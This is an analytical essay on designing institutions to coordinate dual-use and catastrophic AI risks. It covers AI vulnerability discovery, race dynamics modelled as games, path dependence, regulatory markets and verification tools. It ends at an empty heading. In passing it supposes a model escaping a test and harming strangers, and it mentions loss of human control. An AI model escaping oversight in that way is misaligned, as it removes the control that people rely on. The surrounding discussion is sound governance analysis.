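# Designing Institutions to Coordinate Dual-Use and Catastrophic AI Risks

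## The problem and the terms

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The ability to find such flaws helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them.

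AI governance is the set of rules, agencies and agreements meant to keep the benefits of such abilities while limiting the harm. The hardest part is governing AI that can be used for both good and harm, and managing risks that could kill on a mass scale or end human control over the future. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can deliberately design institutions to do this, and about how to tell whether a design has worked.

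### Why one firm or one state is not enough

Anthropic first kept Mythos Preview off general release and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable tool. How much time they have depends on how soon other developers release comparable models. Open-weight models are a particular concern because anyone can download and run their parameters, so a developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing their safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models did about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months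 earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, so the lag is only a rough guide to how much time one firm can give defenders by withholding a model.

The firm that finds the flaws also cannot repair most of them. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted more than ten thousand serious flaws that it and about 50 partners had found. By then it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. The ratio is low partly because many of the reports were recent and some patches are released without public notice. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly.

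Unlike a firm, a state can forbid a release or compel a report, but these powers are weaker beyond its borders. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written with the guidance of more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developers build a model in one country, customers run it in others, and the harm may occur elsewhere. They add that firms can move to escape strict rules, and that a government has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly if it expects its rivals to press ahead.

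Costs are another reason to coordinate. Whoever delays a product or pays for standby capacity bears the expense, while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that each party is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others. This does not mean every rule should be global. Bengio and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of international coordination, including slow negotiation and less room for countries to try out different rules.

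### Terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules that shapes what people, firms or states do, together with the bodies that apply those rules. In the classic account, *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) defined them as the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another, including customs and codes of conduct as well as laws. A statute that makes AI developers report serious incidents, together with the agency that receives the reports, is a formal institution. The software industry has an informal one, under which whoever discovers a flaw normally tells the maintainer in private and publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes within that period.

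That custom is also a coordination mechanism, a rule or procedure that makes each party's choice depend on what others do, or on what it knows they will do. The maintainer hurries because publication is coming, and the finder keeps quiet because the maintainer is working on a patch. The International Health Regulations are a weightier example from public health. As Mengesha describes them, they require states to pass on warning signs within a fixed time, so that all states have the same information while the situation is still uncertain.

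Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds flaws can help both defenders and attackers, and a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine could also help someone else design a pathogen. Outright prohibition blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a model that refuses every request about hacking also refuses requests from defenders.

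A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. This definition is hard to write into a rule because the highest capability keeps rising. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals a successor, Mythos 5.1. A law that sets a fixed capability threshold will eventually cover models that nobody considers advanced.

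A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, such as the deliberate release of a pathogen that kills millions. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's survival or its lasting control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's direction. The third could happen while everyone is alive and prosperous, if people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would fall short of all three if the survivors could rebuild and still governed themselves. Software flaws have not yet caused harm on a catastrophic scale, which makes them convenient to study but an imperfect stand-in for the worst risks.

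Two further terms describe the main obstacles to design. Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make it harder to change course later, even when a better option exists. Some AI rules, for instance, place extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Once a law fixes that threshold, agencies hire and firms plan around it, which makes it harder to switch to a better measure. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. For example, a safety agency might let the leading developers draft its audit standard and end up with one that omits the tests they expect to fail.

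### Design and its doubters

An ambitious claim about AI governance is that institutions are like technologies, in that people can specify what an institution should do, test it, compare it with an alternative, and replace it when something better comes along. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes a version of this claim for populations of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own and interact with one another. It proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Its example is MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents. An experimenter can program the journal's rules and observe how it works.

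That experiment is feasible for software agents but not for governments. The United States and China have no matched copies, and neither would accept randomly assigned rules. For institutions meant to govern people, firms or states, researchers can only test small groups in a laboratory, test parts of an institution, or study whatever historical cases exist.

North (1993) shared this doubt in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, arguing that people do not usually create institutions to be socially efficient. Those with the bargaining power to make formal rules make them to serve their own interests, and each generation learns within the beliefs and arrangements it inherits. On this account, most societies in history got stuck with institutions that could not solve their new problems.

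For AI, this means that the designers are parties to the contest. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic, which sells AI models, decided which defenders would get its strongest model first and set the price they would pay once the free credits, worth up to $100 million, ran out. Those may well have been good decisions, and Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. But the first version was designed by an incumbent, meaning a firm, agency or state that benefits from the present arrangement and has the means to defend it.

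North's history also gives a reason not to take the doubt too far. His 1991 essay cites England's revolution of 1688, which set parliament above the crown. This bound a ruler who might otherwise have seized assets at will, and so gave lenders the security that a capital market needs. It took a revolution, but people did change the rules against the interest of a very powerful party.

Evidence can help test this disagreement. If rules merely reflect who holds power, a new rule that leaves power where it was should change little. If design has an effect of its own, groups with similar interests and strength should behave differently under different rules. The answer may vary from rule to rule, and an institution can be useful without meeting an engineer's ideal. Mengesha proposes a modest standard for cases where strong institutions are missing, which is to judge a coordination mechanism by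 whether it measurably improves on the status quo, without requiring guarantees.

### Laws in years, models in months

Institutions must also keep up with rapid changes in AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their own assessment shows how quickly a careful description can become outdated. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, they described AI systems as unable to carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks reliably. By 22 May, Anthropic had cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the result does not prove that the model could break into a well-guarded company. Still, this is a large change in three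 months, and few legislatures could have held hearings in that time.

Legal thresholds also become outdated. A rule based on training computation suits a period in which most gains come from larger training runs. But developers now also get better results by letting a model compute for longer when answering, which such a rule doesn't measure.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap:

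G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap between them widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula can guide thinking but can't be used to measure the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards may still have margin to spare when the gap is widening, and that a steady gap may already be dangerous. Slow legislation alone is therefore weak evidence of failure, and one has to look at whether the rules in force still constrain the models in use.

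Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. According to Mengesha, nuclear safety and public health built up trust and common procedures over decades of practice, and disasters typically prompted that work. With AI, the potential harm is more severe and the time to respond is shorter, so the mechanisms for coordination would have to exist before a disaster.

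### Four questions for any mechanism

It helps to sort claims that an institution works by asking, in order, whether the parties adopted the mechanism, whether they followed it, whether it changed their behavior, and whether it reduced harm. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next.

For example, Anthropic has adopted the 90-day custom for disclosing software flaws as written policy. Outsiders can partly check whether the company follows it by looking at the dates once the flaws become public. It is harder to show that the deadline changes behaviour, because that requires comparing how fast maintainers patch with and without one. The 75 patches from May are not enough to show this, since maintainers might have written them anyway. Showing that harm fell would require an estimate of the attacks that the patches prevented.

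Much of the encouraging news about AI governance is only about adoption. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release for an interim edition of the assessment that Bengio chairs. Countries show a similar pattern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in verification and compliance, which are needed to find out whether anybody follows the rules. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

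We cannot directly measure whether an institution reduces existential risk. No existential catastrophe has happened, so there is no rate to compare before and after the institution is created, and an extinction would leave nobody to make the comparison. Even for lesser catastrophes, years without one are weak evidence that an institution works. Suppose a working institution would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent, if the institution works, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, if it does nothing. Ten such years should therefore raise the odds that the institution works by a factor of only about 1.1. Raising them tenfold would take about 250 years without a catastrophe, and both the institution and the technology would have changed by then.

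Evidence can bear on the individual steps towards an existential outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki break one kind of path to such an outcome into transitions: a hazardous use or failure of AI has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence, and support for one does not establish the whole chain. The same standard applies to claims about what institutions can do. A test in which inspectors catch hidden work, or in which an alert reaches the right people within hours, is evidence about one transition. Blocking an essential transition lowers the risk along that path, but other paths may bypass it.

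No one method covers all the links. Theory can show which rules would give self-interested parties a reason to comply, given assumptions about what those parties want and know. A laboratory game can change a single rule and hold everything else fixed, but its players risk only small sums of money, far less than what is at stake in a catastrophe. Field studies observe real firms, but mostly in industries where the harm is ordinary and frequent enough to count. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons involved real states and very high stakes, but there are few of them, and many things besides their wording affected their outcomes. Lobbying records can help explain who shaped a rule, but they are little help in working out what it achieved. Existing arrangements for AI are the most directly relevant, but they have the shortest record. These methods go wrong in different ways,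 so agreement between a laboratory result and the history of a treaty is stronger evidence than agreement between two laboratory results.

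## What theory says about designing institutions

### The case for design

Mechanism design is the study of which rules would best attain a given objective, as the Nobel Prize website explains in *Mechanism design theory*. Most economic theory instead takes the rules as given and predicts how people will behave under them. The Independent Institute gives the example of two children squabbling over a pie. Their parents can get a fair division without trusting either child by having one cut and the other choose. The cutter expects to end up with the smaller piece and so cuts as evenly as possible.

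In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) proposed treating institutions as unknowns to solve for. The designer controls which moves each participant can make and what outcome follows from each combination of moves, but not people's preferences, resources or technology. For example, a legislature can order developers to report incidents and fine those that don't, but it can't make them want to report.

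Participants' moves in a mechanism are often messages, and the Nobel committee's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), compares a mechanism to a machine that processes these messages, whether true or false. Suppose several developers want a shared testing laboratory, and each pays in proportion to what it says the laboratory is worth to it. Each gains by understating the value and leaving the rest to pay. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in the 1950s that every decentralised scheme for funding public goods would have this problem. As Hurwicz recounts, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard found a way around it in 1977 for three or more participants. Under their rules, each participant sends a number, which need not be the true value it places on the good. The numbers that self-interest leads participants to send produce an efficient outcome,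 in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

That result assumes that everyone sticks to the permitted moves. Hurwicz distinguishes the game the designer wrote from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Economists sometimes call this self-enforcing, but Hurwicz disagrees because a player who cannot gain from another legal move may still gain from an illegal one. Someone has to make cheating unattractive, and someone has to pay for the staff and information needed to put the rules into practice. Where this is impossible or too expensive, Hurwicz says, even the most attractive mechanism remains an unrealized ideal.

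Enforcers can cheat too, but Hurwicz thinks they can be kept in check without an endless chain of guards. Voters can throw out officials who tolerate corruption, ambitious prosecutors can build careers on exposing it, and some people are honest. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle. But some rules cannot work in some societies, and Prohibition in the United States may have been such a rule. States have no electorate above them to end the chain, so an AI treaty would have to rely on something closer to the circle, with each party watching the others.

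In *The Economist as Engineer*, Alvin Roth (2002) drew on two markets that economists had helped to build to make the case for design: the system that matches new American doctors to hospitals, and the US government's auctions of radio spectrum. Simple models were not enough for either, because some doctors are couples who need two jobs in the same city, and some bidders want a licence only if they also win the one for a neighbouring area. Roth compares the work to engineering because a designer has to deal with all such complications.

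Matching also provides a rare test of whether the rules themselves matter. In a 1991 article, Roth compared the schemes that different regions of Britain had used to place new doctors. Some could produce unstable matches, in which a doctor and a hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Most of those schemes collapsed, though two small ones survived, while the schemes that produced stable matches lasted. Doctors and hospitals were similar across regions, so the difference in rules probably explains much of the difference in results. This is evidence against the view that rules merely reflect who holds power. But the parties in a matching scheme want a match, the scheme runs every year, and failures are visible within months. A regime against catastrophic AI risk would have these advantages only in part, if at all.

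Richard Nelson and Bhaven Sampat, in *Making Sense of Institutions as a Factor Shaping Economic Performance* (2001), called institutions "social technologies". Growing wheat requires both a physical recipe and a way of dividing and coordinating the work. A way of coordinating becomes an institution when it becomes standard. The comparison supports the hope that institutions can improve as machines do, but a social technology is much harder to isolate and test than an engine.

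Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) drew on evidence from communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tended to share eight features: clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors answerable to the users, penalties that started small, cheap ways of settling disputes, official recognition of the right to organise and, in larger systems, several nested levels. Hurwicz notes that Ostrom and colleagues disagreed with Thomas Hobbes's view that enforcement needs an outside sovereign, since members of a group can enforce rules on one another. That is encouraging for states, which have no sovereign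 above them. Frontier developers are also few and easy to identify, like the members of Ostrom's communities. But it is much harder for developers to see what a rival is training than it is for villagers to count a neighbour's cows.

### What designers do not know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that no central planner can collect it. Prices let people respond to one another without anyone knowing everything. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what happened when planners simplified the world to make it countable. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well and was easy to measure, but later generations grew poorly because the foresters had cleared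 away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

AI rules are prone to the same simplification. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Officials can count refusals, and a company knows what it must do, but a model that passes may not be much safer in use.

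Mechanism design is partly a reply to Hayek. Hurwicz studied processes in which each participant at first knows only their own situation, so the rules have to get participants to reveal what they know. Such rules can elicit knowledge that somebody has, but not an answer that nobody has, such as whether a planned model would escape its developer's control.

To deal with that kind of ignorance, designers propose trying rules on a small scale and including ways to revise them. A trial in one industry or state limits the damage from a mistake, and legislators have to reconsider a law that expires after five years. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) draws on Hayek to argue that AI governance should establish a process for solving problems, as a constitution does, and let rival approaches compete.

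This approach answers much of the objection when failures are frequent and small. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a small trial will almost never include the event the rule is meant to prevent. A trial can still show whether inspectors find hidden work or whether reports arrive on time. Revision clauses also give incumbents another chance to weaken the rule at each review.

### A race with numbers

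Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or fast. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The other is careful | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 more by being fast, whatever the other does. Both are therefore fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither were fast.

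If an inspector catches a fast developer with probability q and imposes a penalty P, the expected penalty is qP. A fast developer then gets 4 − qP if the other is careful and 2 − qP if the other is fast, so being careful is the better choice in both cases once qP exceeds 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must be above 4, which is more than the highest payoff a fast developer can get. If they also wrongly punish careful developers 5 per cent of the time, the condition becomes (0.25 − 0.05)P > 1, and the penalty must be above 5. Since nobody can collect more than a firm owns, and states rarely submit to fines, better detection may be the only practical way to meet the condition.

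Repeated interaction can deter cheating without a fine. Suppose the developers meet repeatedly, and each stays careful until it catches the other being fast, after which both are fast permanently. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. If cheating is always detected, staying careful is the better choice when d is at least 1/2. If each round of cheating is detected with probability q, d must be at least 1/(1 + q), which is 0.8 when q is 0.25. A developer that expects this round to settle the race gives the next one little weight, so the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

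The problem changes if the reward for being fast against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Being careful is now the best reply to a careful rival, since 3 is more than 2.5, but being fast is still the best reply to a fast one. This is an assurance game, in which each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a developer thinks the other will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 + 2p from being careful and 2 + 0.5p from being fast, so being careful is better when p is above two-thirds.

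It matters a good deal whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. An expected penalty of 0.5 does not change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where speed is still better by 0.5, but in the assurance game it lowers the confidence each developer needs in the others from two-thirds to one-third. Openness could raise that confidence without punishing anyone, for example through Mengesha's proposed registry of how developers would respond to given scenarios.

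### Which game is an AI race?

Ali Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma among many players if each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, and all would be better off if all held back. A computer-checked proof shows that these conditions lead to a bad outcome, but whether they describe real developers is a judgement, because nobody has measured the payoffs. Dasdan also ranks AI as the hardest of several problems to coordinate, above climate change and nuclear weapons, but the ranking uses a heuristic index built on assessed intensities.

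Developers can have more reason to cut corners when there are more of them. Dasdan credits the economist Thomas Schelling with observing that when the harm from cutting corners falls on everyone, each player bears less of it as the group grows. Suppose cutting corners earns a developer 1 and does harm worth 6, which all developers share equally. With two developers, each bears 3 and has reason to be careful, but with ten, each bears only 0.6 and has reason to cut corners.

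The loss from extinction is not divided in this way, because a developer that causes extinction loses everything, however many rivals it has. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue on related grounds in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier analysed arms races both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from others.

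*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model that contains both games. It builds on earlier work in which a firm that skips safety moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Suppose skipping safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the prize is very large and there is no regulator. The model's formulas then imply a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is between one-third and two-thirds. Above two-thirds, a firm does best to take care if its rival does, but firms that learn by copying successful rivals still tend to end up skipping safety until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. These thresholds count only the firms' own payoffs. If the disaster also kills outsiders, society should want firms to take care at far lower risks, but the firms' incentives don't change.

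Much of the dispute is therefore about beliefs. A developer that thinks racing will probably end in disaster is in an assurance game, and one that thinks the risk is slight is in a prisoner's dilemma. Both kinds may be in the same race, in which case the careful developer cannot rely on reassurance alone, because its rival may prefer to be fast whatever assurances it receives. An expected penalty above 1 works in both versions of the worked example, which is a reason to build verification even if one suspects that the race is an assurance game.

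### Why old rules last

Even a rule that everybody would prefer may fail to replace the existing one. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought the machines because typists knew the layout. W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in a mathematical model that when each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next user, small early accidents can decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one.

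North applied the argument to institutions in a 1990 book. Founding an institution is expensive, and people then acquire skills and build organisations that suit it, and expect others to keep using it. Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), argued that politics is even more prone to the problem than markets are. Politics has no prices to reveal a bad arrangement, it is hard to tell which policy caused which result, and those in power can rewrite the rules to stay there. Legislators also often make rules hard to change in order to bind their successors.

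Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the main example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better came largely from a wartime US Navy trial with serious flaws, and a more careful trial in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. They also argued that if switching costs more than it gains, keeping the old arrangement is efficient, and if switching is worth the cost, somebody can usually profit by organising it. This objection is strong for keyboards but weaker for public institutions, because no entrepreneur can buy a badly designed agency, fix it and keep the proceeds.

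Suppose ten national testing bodies share a standard for evaluating AI models. The standard is worth 2 to each body plus 1 for every body that uses it, so each gets 12. A better standard is worth 4 plus 1 per user, so each would get 14 if all ten switched. The trap is that each body's gain from switching depends on how many of the other nine also switch.

| Others that switch | Value if it stays | Value if it switches |
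|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 14 |

A body that switches alone lowers its payoff from 12 to 5. Each body gains by switching only if at least four others switch too, so ten bodies that all prefer the new standard can remain on the old one indefinitely. Liebowitz and Margolis's point still applies: if retraining staff cost each body more than 2, staying on the old standard would be the right choice.

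A minimum participation clause removes the danger of going first. Each body signs a promise to switch that takes effect only once enough others have signed. With a threshold of five, the signatories would get 9 each when the agreement took effect, less than the 12 they started with. The other five would then want to join, since that would raise their value from 7 to 10, but the first five would have to trust them to do so. With a threshold of nine, signing can never leave a body worse off, because it keeps its 12 until the agreement takes effect and then gets at least 13.

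A threshold of ten gives every body a veto. Suppose one of them sells training in the old standard and earns an extra 3 while it keeps using that standard. It gets 15 now and would get 14 after the change, so it would block any agreement that needed all ten. It couldn't block an agreement that needed only nine, and once the others had switched, it would switch too, because it would get 14 on the new standard and 6 on the old one. Two such incumbents could block a threshold of nine, but the other eight, who gain 2 each, could easily compensate them.

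The participation clause solves only the problem of switching together. Once the bodies have switched, none of them wants to return to the old standard, so no one needs to enforce the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers could sign a pledge of care that binds only if both sign, but each would still gain 1 by secretly breaking it. Such a pledge would need verification as well as a participation clause.

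### Change without replacement

The idea of path dependence can make institutions seem more rigid than they are. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describe several ways an institution can change a great deal while staying in place.

Layering adds new rules to old ones without removing them. Ball's proposal, for example, would create a voluntary certification system alongside existing liability law. Reformers often choose layering because they do not have to defeat the defenders of the old rules. If the new rules work better, they may gradually displace the old ones.

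Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. For example, fixed thresholds for AI models become outdated as the technology advances. Ball points out that they can end up covering small firms that cannot afford to comply. An incumbent that likes the result only has to prevent an update, which is usually easier than repealing a law.

Conversion gives an existing institution a new purpose. The private bodies that write industrial standards began with matters such as screw threads and steel rails, where engineers could settle most questions. Governments now expect them to define fairness for AI systems. Hadfield and Clark object that this is a political choice, made mostly by employees of the companies that will have to follow the standard.

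The wording of a rule is therefore a poor guide to its effects in ten years. A review date offers some protection against drift, and a clearly stated purpose makes conversion easier to notice. Gradual change can also help reformers, who may be able to add inspections to an existing reporting law even if they could never have passed the two together.

### Markets for regulation

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets because governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules and industry lacks the democratic authority. One international standard for managing AI, for example, requires a company to have objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what they mean. In a regulatory market, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would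 compete on cost and efficiency and lose their licences if they failed to deliver the outcomes. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a regime would cover.

In their main example, which concerns biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. An expert group would judge whether each firm's methods justify high confidence that a model does not help people outside government make such weapons. The licensing requirements would become more specific as the experts learned more.

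The idea could also work across borders without a treaty or an agreed standard. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Some audit training data, some test outputs, and one uses panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one that gives it access to the markets it wants. The arrangement would reduce the burden of complying with many regimes, but it would not stop a country from licensing lax regulators and exporting the risk.

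Enforcement remains the government's job. Hadfield and Clark say the model works only if governments are willing to regulate the regulators, and they cite two cases where this oversight failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had left much of the certification to the company and had too little money to supervise it.

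Frontier AI is an awkward case for the scheme because competition among regulators needs many customers, and there are few frontier developers. A government may find five or ten regulators easier to watch than a thousand companies, but this advantage disappears if there are only a handful of companies. Outcomes are also harder to measure. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting road accidents, but for biological weapons it has to rely on expert judgement about tests.

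How regulators are paid also matters. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a thorough regulator incurs a cost of 1 and catches 60 per cent of unsafe firms, while a lax one catches none. Firms can see which kind they face. Over much of the range where safety is at stake, they behave safely only if the regulator is thorough.

Suppose being thorough costs a regulator 1, and the government pays 1.2 for each unsafe firm caught. A thorough regulator deters its firms from unsafe conduct, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a lax regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore learn to be lax, and firms become unsafe again. A flat payment of 1.2 does no better, because a lax regulator receives it too and saves the cost of being thorough. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct.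 A thorough regulator then gains 0.2 after costs, and a lax one gains nothing.

Even in the model, the market can stay stuck in a bad state for a long time, because if firms are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a thorough regulator often misses an unsafe firm, forfeits its payment and loses money. A larger payment would help, but it would also encourage strict regulation where the risks are low. The simulated market has 50 firms and 50 regulators that learn by imitation, so it only loosely resembles a market with a few large companies that plan ahead.

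The scheme also depends on the government's ability to discover what the regulator missed. Accidents and complaints will reveal some of this for ordinary harms. For a catastrophe, the government has to discover the problem before the harm occurs, through repeat inspections, whistleblowers or some other check that does not depend on the private regulator. Vigilant payment makes such a check more valuable but does not provide one, so Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians remains.

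### Protection in return for certification

Ball proposes a voluntary version of regulatory markets. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it broke the standards, and the protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

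Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a certifier ignores violations and one of its clients causes serious harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every client loses its protection. Each developer then has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

The threat to revoke a certifier's licence has to be believable. If a commission revoked the licence of a certifier used by several leading developers, it would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, giving them strong reason to fight the decision together. A lenient certifier would therefore become harder to punish as it attracted more developers. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct.

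Voluntary membership depends on developers fearing lawsuits enough to accept audits in exchange for protection from them. That may hold for fraud or property damage, but a lawsuit is a much weaker threat when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or would leave no court to hear the case. Ball suggests that legislators could reduce or remove the protection above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in damage. The protection also does not cover a developer's own use of its models, so a company could still be sued if its model escaped from a test and harmed strangers.

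### Software that helps people coordinate

All these schemes require parties to find out what others are doing and to trust what they learn. The research organisation Forethought suggests in its 2026 article series that AI could make both easier. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six AI tools that would help groups make decisions, negotiate for their users, settle disputes cheaply, introduce people who could usefully cooperate, check institutions' public claims against their internal records, and verify compliance with agreements without exposing the parties' secrets.

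Confidential verification bears most directly on a race. Two organisations would agree on a set of questions and hire an AI auditor. The auditor would read all of one side's data, report its conclusions and any signs of obstruction to both sides, and then delete the data. In the worked example, this would raise q, the chance of catching a developer that breaks its promise, while letting honest developers keep their trade secrets. It could make some agreements possible that no penalty could support today.

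Forethought does not think the technology is ready. The most useful versions need very high reliability, and perhaps hardware that can prove which program it is running. An organisation with something to hide may manipulate the data it hands over. Similarly, theorems in mechanism design show that parties to an automated negotiation will sometimes benefit from misleading even a neutral mediator. The tools also leave most enforcement to someone else. Automated arbitration could release money that the parties had set aside in advance, but beyond that it needs courts to uphold its decisions. An auditor that catches a state breaking an AI treaty can report the breach, but the other states still have to decide how to respond.

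These tools are themselves dual-use. Forethought warns that they could help companies fix prices, criminals organise or a small group plot a coup. It considers the confidential tools especially open to such abuse. The secrecy that protects a developer's designs can also hide a cartel's plans. Forethought expects the benefits to outweigh the harms for some versions, partly because people will probably build the technology anyway, but treats the question as open.

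The same problem affects what Forethought calls "charter tech", software that would read a draft constitution, company charter or treaty and predict how people will exploit it. Researchers could test it first on communities that often change their rules, such as open-source projects, and compare its predictions with what happened. Charter tech would give designers some of the foresight that Hayek and Scott thought they lacked, but it would also show anyone planning to capture an institution where the weak points are. Forethought therefore wants the tools to be transparent and widely available.

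## Laboratory games and simulation exercises

In the collective-risk game, players pay into a common fund and risk losing their remaining money if the fund falls short of a threshold. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as a small-scale model of climate negotiations. Students played in groups of six. Each received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into the fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group, and they knew this chance in advance.

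A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group went home with €20. If nobody paid anything, each student would keep an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Unsurprisingly, none of the ten groups at 10 per cent reached the target, and only one of ten did at 50 per cent. But only half the groups reached it at 90 per cent, where success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. The students could see one another's payments but could not discuss a plan.

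### Uncertainty about the threshold

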